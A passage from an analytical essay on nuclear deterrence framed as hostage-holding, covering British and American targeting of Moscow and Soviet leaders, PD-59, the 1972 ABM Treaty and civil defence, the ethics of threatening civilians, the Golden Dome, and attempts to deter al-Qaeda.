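The aim of the city options was to make each city stop functioning. By 1978 that meant severely damaging 40 percent of its buildings. Officials expected this to kill at least 40 percent of the people there outright and leave another 15 percent needing hospital treatment. Duff's group thought that threatening the bunkers would deter most reliably and threatening targets outside Moscow least, but that any of the options would be adequate.

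In practice, the bunker option threatened several million Muscovites as well as the Soviet leadership. It needed about twice as many warheads as any other option, many of them landing inside Moscow, and they would have had to explode at ground level, which spreads far more fallout. Ainslie argues that it would probably have killed at least as many people immediately as an ordinary attack on the city, and more later.

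Owen proposed a much lower standard, a million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union. He doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for the limited gain from attacking Britain alone. Quinlan thought this standard was about ten times too low. In a reply quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, he questioned whether the Soviets would believe that a country would "choose incineration rather than subjugation" to inflict so modest a strike. But Britain would face incineration whether it killed one million people or ten million, so the larger threat isn't obviously easier to believe. Quinlan's reply also didn't really address Owen's comparison between what the Soviets would lose and what they would gain.

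The ministers who had asked for the study did not see it for about six months. A Treasury official had pointed out that if targets outside Moscow were good enough, it was hard to see why Britain needed Chevaline. Callaghan put off the discussion and approved another year of funding for the project. Margaret Thatcher's government then chose the American Trident missile, partly because it could threaten some of the bunkers. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Moscow informally remained the British force's main target after the Cold War.

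France changed its stated targets more openly. During the Cold War its leaders threatened Soviet cities, reasoning that a weaker country could deter a stronger one if it could destroy more than the attacker would gain by conquering it. Later presidents spoke of an adversary's "centres of power". In January 2006 Jacques Chirac said that, against a regional power, France could strike these directly and did not have to choose between inaction and annihilation. Emmanuel Macron described them in 2020 as political, economic and military nerve centres. In March 2026 he announced a larger arsenal and a closer role for European allies, but said the French president alone would still decide whether to fire. Most governments keep their nerve centres in a capital full of civilians, so striking them would still endanger a city, although the newer language sounds more discriminating.

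### What Carter told planners to threaten

When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, the United States had enough warheads to threaten Soviet cities, armies and leaders at the same time, and was already doing so. Destroying the Soviet political and military leadership was one of the four main objectives of American plans for general war. Carter's administration reconsidered how much this threat and the others contributed to deterrence.

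In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* (1978), Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, forwarded a review of targeting. The reviewers conceded that they were "not sure what deters the Soviets", but they thought the Soviets were seriously preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war, and to come out of it with forces that could dominate the postwar world. Threatening population and industry might not be the best way to deter such an opponent, particularly in a crisis short of general war. The reviewers recommended making a Soviet victory look as improbable as possible by threatening Soviet forces and the system that commanded them. Much of this was deterrence by denial.

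Carter's senior officials disagreed about what deterred Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes a White House meeting on 4 April 1979 at which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was the real deterrent, a view that Defense Secretary Harold Brown did not share.

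The committee met again on 26 April and discussed the bunkers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), Brown said that nobody knew where the Soviet leaders would be in a war or how they would function. American weapons covered their peacetime offices and the known bunkers, but there were many bunkers, and the Americans could not be sure they had found them all. An intelligence officer added that analysts kept finding more, most of them not new, and that the Soviets were paying increasing attention to airborne command posts. Brown said the bunkers were one reason accurate warheads were useful.

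Brzezinski was also interested in threatening the rulers' control over the country. He wanted to know how the United States could do more damage to ethnic Russians and create fears that the Soviet Union would dissolve. Brown asked whether the regions would "fly apart or rally round the flag". Regions that the United States spared in the hope that they would secede could instead stay loyal and help Moscow keep fighting and recover.

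The shelters were only part of the reason for a new directive. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) attributes the wider change in American policy to a conservative turn at home, fear of growing Soviet capabilities, and advances in missile defence and command technology. William Odom, the Army officer on Brzezinski's staff who drafted much of the directive, was more excited by satellites. In his memoir, a chapter of *Getting MAD* (Sokolski, 2004), he recalls realising that satellites could locate a moving army quickly enough for a missile to hit it.

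Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. He told planners to make it possible to aim most of the first American response at "military and control targets". *Nuclear Employment PD* (Odom and Welch, 1980), which contains the final draft, lists these as nuclear forces, military command and communications, other military forces, and industries that gave them immediate support. Carter also wanted plans for attacking "the political control system" and industry in general, which a president could carry out promptly or hold back for a long time. American war plans had always given priority to military targets, although newspapers suggested that the United States was turning away from cities. Odom thought that bombing an advancing army made more sense than bombing leadership facilities.

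Planners in both countries took Soviet spending on protection as evidence of what Soviet leaders valued. That inference is weaker than it looks, because governments also protect what they can and what they need in order to fight. A few hundred officials are much easier to shelter in bunkers than the population of Leningrad. The United States had an airborne command post for its own president, but nobody took this as evidence that he did not value American cities. The Soviets also made plans to protect ordinary people, which by the British chiefs' reasoning implies that Soviet leaders valued them too. Brown mentioned a civil defence exercise for the city of Petropavlovsk in which the planners expected casualties of about 16 percent among the people covered.

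### Killing the people one has to bargain with

When PD-59 leaked in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked of a strike on Soviet command centres, "Who would be there to turn off the war?" Spelled out, his objection runs as follows:

1. To stop a nuclear war partway, someone on the other side has to accept terms and order the remaining forces to hold their fire.
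2. In a state as centralised as the Soviet Union, very few people have the authority to do this, and they need working communications.
3. A successful attack on the leadership and its command centres kills these people or cuts them off.
4. The surviving forces may then fire anyway, on standing orders or because local commanders decide to.
5. The attacker has therefore thrown away its best chance of saving its own cities.

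The fourth premise is the least certain. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, raised it at the April meeting when he asked whether it would be wise to destroy Moscow's ability to hold back its own forces. Brown replied that without central control the Soviets would use their reserve less efficiently. Aaron thought the answer depended on whether those forces would strike automatically once the leaders were gone. Both could be right, since a disorganised attack by a few hundred missiles would be less efficient but would still destroy many American cities. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought a key question was how authority would pass down the Soviet chain of command, but nobody at the meeting could answer it.

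The second part of the objection applies before any missile has landed. A leader who expects to die whatever he does has little reason to hold back. In the formula from the first section, p0 here stands for his chance of dying if he holds back. If a crisis convinces him that the Americans are about to strike anyway, p0 rises towards p1 and the threat stops deterring him, however much he values his life.

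Leadership targeting tends to raise p0 during a crisis, when raising it is most dangerous. Brown observed that a successful attack on Soviet leaders appeared to require very early strikes, before they could disperse. Soviet planners could work this out too, and would have to assume that the Americans had most reason to strike first in any serious crisis. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, warned that the reported emphasis on leadership and command targets could only make the Soviets feel more vulnerable.

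The standard reply is that a president can threaten the leaders without attacking them at the outset. General Jones pointed out that existing plans already contained leadership options that the president could use or withhold, and PD-59 called for the same choice. Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, added that one could distinguish military command from the national political leadership. In principle this answers both parts of the objection, because the leaders stay alive to negotiate and have a reason to do so.

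Withholding an attack on the leaders was much harder in practice. If they were best hit early, every hour of waiting weakened the threat that was supposed to restrain them. Jones himself doubted that they would be at the targeted sites when the weapons arrived. The 1978 review had found that American forces and communications would not last long enough to support withholding attacks on cities and industry, and the same weakness would affect a withheld attack on the leaders. Most awkwardly, PD-59 put military command and communications among the targets for the first response, so the Americans might spare the Soviet leader but destroy his means of telling his forces to stop.

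Britain could hardly withhold anything. Its navy saw Polaris as a last resort, to be fired once, and in 1981 the head of the navy was still insisting on a single target list. The British threat could work only before a war, because after firing at Moscow Britain would have had little left to bargain with. Having no Soviet negotiator therefore mattered less to Britain than to Washington.

### How the Soviets saw it

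Most of the evidence from the Soviet side came out after the Cold War, and it contradicts the belief, important to the designers of PD-59, that Moscow thought it could win. Later studies cited by the National Security Archive found that Soviet military leaders expected neither side to win, had "no working definition of victory", and had little confidence that their country would survive. Shulman had suspected this in 1980. He thought Washington was giving Soviet military writings too much weight, and remarked that anyone in Moscow who read the American equivalents could easily conclude that the Americans believed in victory too.

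The Soviets did not adopt the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD) either. Under that doctrine, each side should leave its own society open to the other's retaliation. The defence analyst Henry Rowen, in his introduction to the collection edited by Sokolski, says the Soviets "rejected MAD as policy". He says they took a long time to decide that nuclear war was unwinnable and never accepted that being vulnerable was a good thing. They kept building air defences, shelters and new missiles well after American theorists thought they should have stopped.

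A government can reject that doctrine and still be restrained by the threat. Hippias did not have to approve of his children's capture to give up Athens for them. If Soviet leaders doubted that their country could survive a nuclear war, they had the fear that deterrence by punishment requires. Building shelters was a sensible response to that fear, and a predictable one from leaders trying to get their hostages back.

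Odom later interviewed Soviet officers and learned that, from the late 1970s, they had leaned towards confining the use of nuclear weapons to Europe and avoiding attacks on either superpower's homeland. In effect, each side would have kept the other's cities as hostages while fighting over Germany, which is close to what McNamara had proposed at Ann Arbor. But the officers were describing military plans years afterwards, and their accounts do not establish whether Politburo members feared more for themselves or for the population, the question on which Brown had disagreed with Vance and Brzezinski.

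## The 1972 missile-defence treaty and the choice to leave cities exposed

By 1966 the American government had to decide whether to join the Soviets in building defences against nuclear missiles. The Army had designed a missile defence called Nike-X, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to put it around 25 cities, and Congress had voted money to prepare for production. McNamara advised President Johnson not to use it to protect cities from a large Soviet attack. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's missiles.

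### How a shield can make war more likely

Suppose country B has 1,000 warheads, and country A builds interceptors that can stop 200 of them. If B attacks first with everything it has, 800 warheads get through and A loses its cities. But if A attacks first and destroys 800 warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 200. The interceptors would therefore save A's cities only if A struck first.

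Before A built the shield, its leaders could expect to lose their cities if they attacked. Now they might not, so p1 in the formula from the first section has dropped and B's threat has weakened. B's planners can count A's interceptors but can't be sure of A's intentions. They may build more warheads until enough would survive, which would leave A about as exposed as before and both countries poorer. If a crisis comes before they have finished, they may fire first, because they could lose the ability to retaliate if they wait. *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) defined a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. With a shield, an attacker can get the same result without destroying all of them.

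McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 without Nike-X and with each of two versions of it. Both versions included a thin defence of the whole country. The lighter one added short-range interceptors around 25 cities, and the heavier one added many more around 50 cities.

| American defence | Soviet response | American deaths if the Soviets strike first | American deaths if the US strikes first |
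|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing plans | None | 100 million | 80 million |
| Lighter | None | 15 million | 15 million |
| Heavier | None | 10 million | 5 million |
| Lighter | 200 more mobile missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
| Heavier | 650 more mobile missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

The last column would worry Moscow, because with the heavier defence an American president considering a first strike could expect to lose 5 million people instead of 80 million. McNamara thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would build enough missiles to restore the threat.

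McNamara concluded that, once the Soviets responded, the damage to the United States would not fall "in any meaningful sense". His own figures don't quite support this. Even after the Soviet response, the heavier defence would save 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike, at a cost he put at $20 billion or perhaps twice that. The economics also depended on how many American deaths the Soviets thought they needed, and the race would have been expensive for them if they liked large margins as much as McNamara did. If 22 million deaths were enough, they could offset each dollar of American defence spending with 25 cents of their own. At 44 million the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the Soviets would spend about $1.67 for each American dollar.

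The best evidence that governments react in this way came from Washington. American intelligence thought a very heavy attack would overwhelm the interceptors around Moscow. The Pentagon was nevertheless speeding up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and buying Minuteman III missiles with three separately aimed warheads each. It had also spent about $1.2 billion developing decoys and other ways to get warheads past defences. McNamara explained that the United States had to plan for Soviet defences around other major cities, although it had no firm evidence of them.

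In a *Foreign Affairs* article included in Muskie's *Counterforce Strategy* (1974), Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht describe a rival view of arms races, in which technological momentum and domestic politics influence weapons decisions much more than the other side's actions do. If this view is right, a country that gives up its missile defences may get nothing in return.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did not accept it at first either. McNamara put the case to him over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* reports that Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real problem. He said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defences, and he complained of a "commercial approach".

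That September McNamara announced a thin defence, mainly against the few missiles China was expected to have. In the same speech, excerpted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy system would give the Soviets a strong reason to enlarge their offensive forces enough to cancel it out.

### What the treaty allowed

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its main terms were:

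- Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory or "a base for such a defense".
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site had to fit within a circle of 150 kilometres' radius and could have at most 100 interceptors.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or launchers that could reload rapidly.
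- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward.
- Neither side could interfere with the satellites and other means by which its rival checked compliance.
- Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests".

The limits on radars prevented either side from secretly expanding its defences beyond what the treaty allowed. Interceptors are useless without large radars to guide them, and these take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* also required the two sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence.

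A hundred interceptors made little difference to a large attack. McNamara's staff had projected that the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads by 1976, so even if every Soviet interceptor hit its target, more than 98 percent of the warheads would get through.

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut each side's permitted sites from two to one. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each could switch to the other kind of site once, after giving notice. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1977) records that it came into force in May 1976. By then the American site had closed. Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that the United States shut it within months of activating it in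 October 1975, because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

Grand Forks fitted the theory well because its interceptors protected missiles that could retaliate and left American cities undefended. Moscow fitted it less well because the defences there covered several million people. But 100 interceptors could not protect them from an American attack, though they were a more serious obstacle to Britain's smaller nuclear force.

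The treaty was less successful at its other stated aim, curbing the race in offensive weapons. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles, although they had agreed not to build the nationwide defences that the extra warheads were supposed to overcome. In the introduction to the volume edited by Sokolski, Rowen says that the whole series of arms negotiations had little practical effect on nuclear capabilities.

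### Shelters and evacuation

The treaty limited missile defences but not civil defence, so a government could still evacuate its cities, and the Soviet Union had extensive plans for doing so. In 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, reported that a worrying "asymmetry" had developed. Senator William Proxmire called this "a four-bit word for 'gap'" when he opened a hearing that April, published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). He asked why the administration wanted to cut its own civil defence budget by about a quarter if the gap mattered, and whether the Soviet programme came from a willingness to fight a nuclear war or a fear that one was unavoidable.

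Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, told the hearing that the gap allowed the Soviets to use Americans as hostages in a new way. If the Soviets evacuated their cities and then attacked only American missiles and bombers, the president could strike back at Soviet cities, but most of the inhabitants would have left. Americans would still be in their own cities, within reach of a second Soviet strike, and fear for them might stop the president from retaliating at all.

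Nitze supported his case for shelters with evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where he had helped direct the American bombing survey. Most of the few people who had used the crude shelters there survived, even directly under the explosion. In *Foreign Affairs* that January he had also cited a Soviet manual which claimed that evacuation and shelter would hold deaths to 3 or 4 percent of the population. The CIA was less optimistic, estimating in 1978 that Soviet casualties would be well over 100 million with only a few hours' warning, and in the low tens of millions if the Soviets had a week or more to empty the cities and protect the evacuees.

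The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared the government's estimates in a 1979 study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The table gives the percentage of each country's population killed, from the lowest estimate to the highest. In every case the Soviets strike first and the United States retaliates.

| Targets | Americans at home | Americans evacuated | Soviets at home | Soviets evacuated |
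|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces and other military targets | 14–27 | 18–25 | 15–24 | 6–9 |
| The same, plus the economy | 35–77 | 10–43 | 20–40 | 9–14 |
| The same, plus the population itself | 60–88 | 28–51 | 40–50 | 22–26 |

The ranges are wide because the agencies made different guesses about how people would behave. The Defense Department got 10 percent for evacuated Americans by assuming that 80 percent of people in endangered areas would leave and improvise shelters good enough to cut their radiation dose to one twenty-fifth. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency got 43 percent by assuming a heavier attack, evacuation only from cities of more than 25,000 people, and decent shelter for a third of the people outside those cities.

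The study attributes the lower Soviet figures mainly to the larger warheads on Soviet missiles and to the assumption that the Soviets would strike first, so the figures don't prove that Soviet shelters worked. It also warns that most of what the models left out would raise the death toll.

Evacuating Soviet cities could still have kept deaths below McNamara's threshold of 20 percent of the population. After an evacuation, a US attack on military and economic targets would have killed 9 to 14 percent, or about 24 to 37 million people. The Pentagon's contractor reasoned in 1979 that the United States would have had to target the evacuees to raise deaths above 20 percent.

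But a government can't evacuate steel mills, and the studies assumed that either side would wreck 70 to 90 percent of the economic value it attacked. It also couldn't keep tens of millions of people in villages and dugouts for long. The United States would have seen them leave and could have put more bombers and submarines on alert. Worst of all, it might have taken the evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming, whereas Schelling's kindergarten was meant to show that no attack was coming.

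### Intending, threatening and leaving exposed

Many people thought it was wrong for peace to depend on leaving civilians exposed to attack. Greenwood and Nacht report the complaint that the ABM Treaty merely codified an immoral relationship in which each population was hostage to the other side's weapons. The strategist Fred Iklé attacked the arrangement in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973, and Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) reprints his main passages. He wrote that "assured genocide" would be a more honest name for assured destruction, and that the method rested on "the mass killing of hostages", which the world had condemned since the Dark Ages.

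Iklé also objected on practical grounds that deterrence could not prevent accidents or restrain a dictator in his bunker with nothing left to lose. He wanted missile defences, more accurate weapons, and an end to plans for instant retaliation, so that leaders would have time to correct a mistake.

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that October. According to Greenwood and Nacht, he said that Iklé had exaggerated how rigid American plans were, and that neither technology nor strategy could change the mutual hostage relationship. Rowen reduces mutual assured destruction to two rules, to aim at people and not to defend against the enemy's weapons, and observes that supporters justified each rule either as a good idea or as the only thing possible. Iklé was mostly attacking the doctrine as a choice, while Panofsky was mostly describing a situation he thought no one could change. If no missile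 defence can work, a government does no wrong by failing to build one, but it still has to decide what to aim at.

A government may intend to kill civilians, threaten to kill them, or leave its own civilians where someone else could kill them, and these three things are easy to confuse.

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, thought it was wrong to intend to kill civilians, even if that intention kept the peace. He imagined a holiday weekend with no road deaths because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper. That would be no way to regulate traffic, he said, however well it worked. He still thought it acceptable for a country to aim only at military targets and let its enemy be deterred by the civilian deaths that would follow as a side effect.

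Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, answered both points in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that the babies on the bumpers suffer terribly, while the people of Moscow and New York go to work and raise families, often without thinking about the missiles. He also argued that if a strategy needs the civilian deaths to deter, its designers can hardly call them incidental. Walzer still wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it." He thought that killing the hostages would be monstrous, but he accepted the threat as a bad answer to a permanent emergency.

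A president might threaten to fire while privately resolving never to do so. But the threat works through submarine crews and missile officers who train to carry it out, and they can't all be told it is a bluff. The American Catholic bishops, in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence. They rejected attacks on cities even in retaliation for attacks on American ones, and accepted deterrence only as a temporary step towards disarmament. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1996 advisory opinion that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it.

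Leites, in *Once More on What We Should Not Do Even in the Worst*, opposed planning to attack cities, whether in a first strike or in retaliation, on military as well as moral grounds. The military case is strong once a war has begun, because the threat has already failed to deter and killing the hostages would not bring back anyone killed at home.

Exposure is different because the ABM Treaty left the signatories' own people undefended. This makes it more like the ancient practice of exchanging hostages as pledges than like a kidnapping. A government can defend the choice as it defends other public risks, by arguing that its citizens are safer overall. The US Senate debated the treaty and approved it by 88 votes to 2, but nobody consulted the Soviet public. Still, leaving New York undefended reassured Moscow only because Soviet missiles could destroy New York, so defending exposure on these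 grounds means relying on the other side's threat.

### Withdrawal and the Golden Dome

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush argued that the United States and Russia no longer needed to base their relationship on their ability to destroy each other. He wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue states", meaning countries such as North Korea that might acquire a few long-range missiles. During his campaign he had said he would first offer Russia amendments to the treaty, but according to the Arms Control Association his administration never proposed any.

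The arms race that the treaty's defenders feared did not follow at once. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by the START II treaty, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But both countries kept reducing their deployed arsenals, and in 2010 they agreed to limit deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 each. This doesn't prove McNamara wrong, because the United States built only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to protect its cities from Russia. Russia was also developing weapons that could get past a larger shield. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several of them, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to the American withdrawal.

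In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, soon renamed the Golden Dome. It was meant to stop attacks by major powers as well as rogue states, and the order called for interceptors in space, which the 1972 treaty had banned. That May Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system in about three years.

The physicists Lamb and Grego argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that the plan cannot work at a bearable cost. Three weeks later they published *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) similarly argues that the system could cause an arms race without giving the protection it promises. Even a shield that won't work could have this effect, because missiles and submarines take many years to build and a cautious rival has to prepare for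 the chance that it will work. McNamara did the same when he planned for Soviet defences he had not seen.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising and accused Washington of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. That September, Putin offered to keep to New START's warhead limits for a year after the treaty expired, but warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. In October he announced a long test flight of the nuclear-powered missile. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits.

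It is hard to blame the Golden Dome for much of this, because both countries' efforts began before Trump ordered it. Russia had been working on its new missile for years, and the Pentagon's estimates of China's stockpile rose from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China may have been reacting to earlier American defences, to more accurate American missiles, or to neither. The Golden Dome gives both governments another reason to continue, but nobody can yet say how many warheads it has added.

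Golden Dome's purpose may also be narrower than the first announcements suggested. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against small attacks and "decapitation" strikes, which are meant to kill the leadership. A shield limited to those tasks would leave most Americans as exposed to a large Russian attack as the ABM Treaty did.

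### Aiming at something else

American officials have long said that they do not target civilians. When the Catholic bishops were drafting their letter, the White House told them that the United States did not target the Soviet population "as such". The bishops also learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets inside Moscow. In 2013 the Pentagon went further and reported that, under President Obama's guidance, the United States did not rely on a countervalue strategy, would not intentionally target civilians, and required its war plans to follow the law of armed conflict. The Biden administration repeated that legal requirement in 2024.

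In a 2021 article in *International Security*, Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner, a political scientist and a lawyer at Stanford, set out what this commitment should mean. On their reading, the law forbids attacks on civilians, even in reprisal for attacks on American cities. It also forbids strikes on military targets if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, and requires planners to use conventional weapons or the smallest effective nuclear ones. Killing a country's whole political leadership would also be illegal, because many officials have no part in the fighting. Much of what McNamara and Carter planned would violate these rules.

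Such rules could save many lives. In the 1979 estimates, an American attack that also targeted the population would kill 40 to 50 percent of Soviets in their homes, while one confined to military targets would kill 15 to 24 percent. Part of that difference comes from the agencies' assumptions about shelter, but the rest probably still amounts to tens of millions of people.

But even the smaller attack would kill roughly 40 to 60 million people, about as many as McNamara thought necessary to deter. Modern arsenals are smaller, but many military targets are still in or near cities. A Russian or Chinese leader considering a large war would therefore have much the same reason to hold back whether American planners aimed at apartment blocks or at the command posts among them, and could not check which were on the target list.

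The disavowal matters more in a small war. A president who followed it would not destroy a foreign city in return for the loss of an American one, although Szilard's price list required that exchange. But if planners aim at missiles and command posts instead, they revive the danger Schelling saw in threatening silos, which is that the owner will fire first.

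## Al-Qaeda after 2001, a group without territory to threaten

In September 2001, the Islamist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. On 1 June 2002, less than two weeks before the United States left the ABM Treaty, President Bush told graduating army cadets that Cold War deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend" (*Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point*, Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002).

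That September the claim became official policy in the White House's National Security Strategy. The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* opens with a passage from the same speech. The chapter's central claim was that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" (quoted at the time by the Arms Control Association). The enemy's fighters sought martyrdom, and their "most potent protection is statelessness" (quoted in Wilner 2008, *Global Counterterrorism*).

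Trager and Zagorcheva divide the usual argument that terrorists cannot be deterred into three claims: they are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no known location to retaliate against. The first is the weakest. Punishment can deter anyone whose decisions depend somewhat on the consequences, and the hijackers of 2001, however repugnant their aims, had spent a long time carefully arranging money, visas and flying lessons.

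### Who is willing to die

A threat of death is unlikely to deter a man who already plans to die in an attack, but most people in a terrorist organisation don't plan to die. Brad Roberts, a defence analyst whom Wilner quotes, observed that al-Qaeda's leaders are "inspired by martyrdom – but not their own."

Even future attackers may be easier to deter early on. Suppose a recruit values a successful attack at 100 and prison at minus 50. When he is deciding whether to join, the plot may have a 10 percent chance of succeeding. His expected gain is then 10, and any chance of prison above 20 percent outweighs it. On the morning of the attack, the plot may have an 80 percent chance of succeeding, so his expected gain is 80 and even certain prison would not stop him. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to threaten people at the recruiting and planning stages. Plots are harder for police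 to detect then, but the threat can work even if police detect fewer of them.

States can also rely on denial, which means making attacks more likely to fail, but attackers may then look for an easier target. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better guarded.

### What al-Qaeda held dear

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked its advisers what members of al-Qaeda held dear and how the United States could put those things at risk. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a report for the research institute RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) wrote that it was a mistake to treat al-Qaeda as a single actor. They divided it into leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, financiers, preachers, sympathetic populations and supportive states, and found that these had different things to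 lose.

| Part of the network | What it could lose | What Davis and Jenkins suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power, the cause, family and tribe | Turn them against each other; convince them that attacking the United States hurts the cause |
| Foot soldiers | The cause, excitement | Make missions riskier |
| Financiers | Wealth, power, life | Take their money; imprison, kill or dishonour them |
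| Religious leaders | Status, personal and family welfare | Discredit and monitor them; cut off their funds |
| Supportive states | Power, their own political goals | Strikes, incursions and sanctions |

Several of these measures don't involve a hostage. Spreading distrust among leaders weakens them whether or not they hold back. Making missions riskier is a form of denial. Davis and Jenkins thought it could work even on would-be martyrs, because dying in a failed mission has little of the appeal of dying in a spectacular one. The financiers are the best candidates for ordinary punishment. Some lived comfortably with their families while funding al-Qaeda's operations, and a government could seize their money or leave it alone, depending on what they did next.

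But most of the financiers and preachers lived under other governments, notably those of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan. Those governments would have to do the punishing, and Davis and Jenkins thought persuading them would be much harder than finding things to threaten. Davis and Jenkins also suggested withholding privileges such as travel from terrorists' families, a milder measure than Israel's demolition of attackers' family homes.

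Their most unusual proposal, which divided their research team, was about biological weapons. They wanted people in the Middle East to discuss what would happen if terrorists released a disease such as smallpox in the United States. Travellers would carry it to the Middle East, where poor medical care would leave many people exposed. In the fuller version, writers in the region would also warn that some form of mass-casualty retaliation was likely.

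A smallpox epidemic by itself comes close to an ideal hostage threat. Terrorists who released the virus would endanger their own families and supporters, and could spare them this danger by not releasing it. The threat would not depend on American resolve, because the disease would spread without any American decision to retaliate. But this works only for contagious diseases, which excludes anthrax, and only on people who would not accept those deaths in order to hurt the United States.

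In 2002, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, received almost the same question and declined to answer it in the form requested. Its report, *Discouraging Terrorism*, called it irresponsible to "spin out a list of what terrorists value" and match each item with a threat. Terrorists keep their motives secret, outsiders can only guess at them from targets and statements, and what terrorists value changes with their opportunities, leaders and audiences. The panel listed some things that terrorists plainly care about, including families, comrades, weapons, money and a vision of the future, but it could not say which of them a threat would reach.

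The panel contrasted this with the Cold War, when Soviet leaders clearly valued their country's survival. The contrast understates how hard deterrence was then, since Carter's officials disagreed about what those leaders most feared losing. But those officials at least knew the location of cities they could threaten, such as Leningrad. The panel also recognized that threatening a terrorist's cause may not deter him if he believes God has guaranteed its victory, because he then sees no chance of losing.

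### Eradication leaves nothing to trade

Before September 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders had little reason to expect heavy punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against Americans from 1983 to 1998, and the United States responded with military force three times. After the 1998 embassy bombings, President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on sites in Afghanistan and Sudan, which Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, mocked as ineffective. Wilner therefore calls the 2001 attacks a failure to apply deterrence, since Washington had never clearly and credibly threatened al-Qaeda.

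After 2001, the United States set out to destroy al-Qaeda. Davis and Jenkins point out that al-Qaeda knew it faced eradication, so it is unclear what either side could offer the other. Wilner asks whether its leaders could have believed that American forces would stop hunting them if they stopped their attacks.

If the hostage was bin Laden's own life, he had little more to fear from attacking than from holding back, both before and after 2001. His chances of being killed if he attacked (p1 in the formula from the first section) and if he didn't (p0) were both fairly low before 2001 and both high afterwards. Suppose that in 2002 he saw a 60 percent chance of being killed within a few years if he ordered another large attack, and a 55 percent chance if he didn't. The threat could then deter him only through that difference of five percentage points, however much he wanted to live.

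He may even have wanted the retaliation. The National Academies panel thought that terrorists might welcome it, particularly if it killed civilians, because it would make them look like victims and bring in recruits. If so, L is negative for that kind of punishment, and greater certainty of it makes an attack more attractive. But a bombing campaign that helps a group recruit can also kill its leaders, so the net effect depends on which the leaders care about more.

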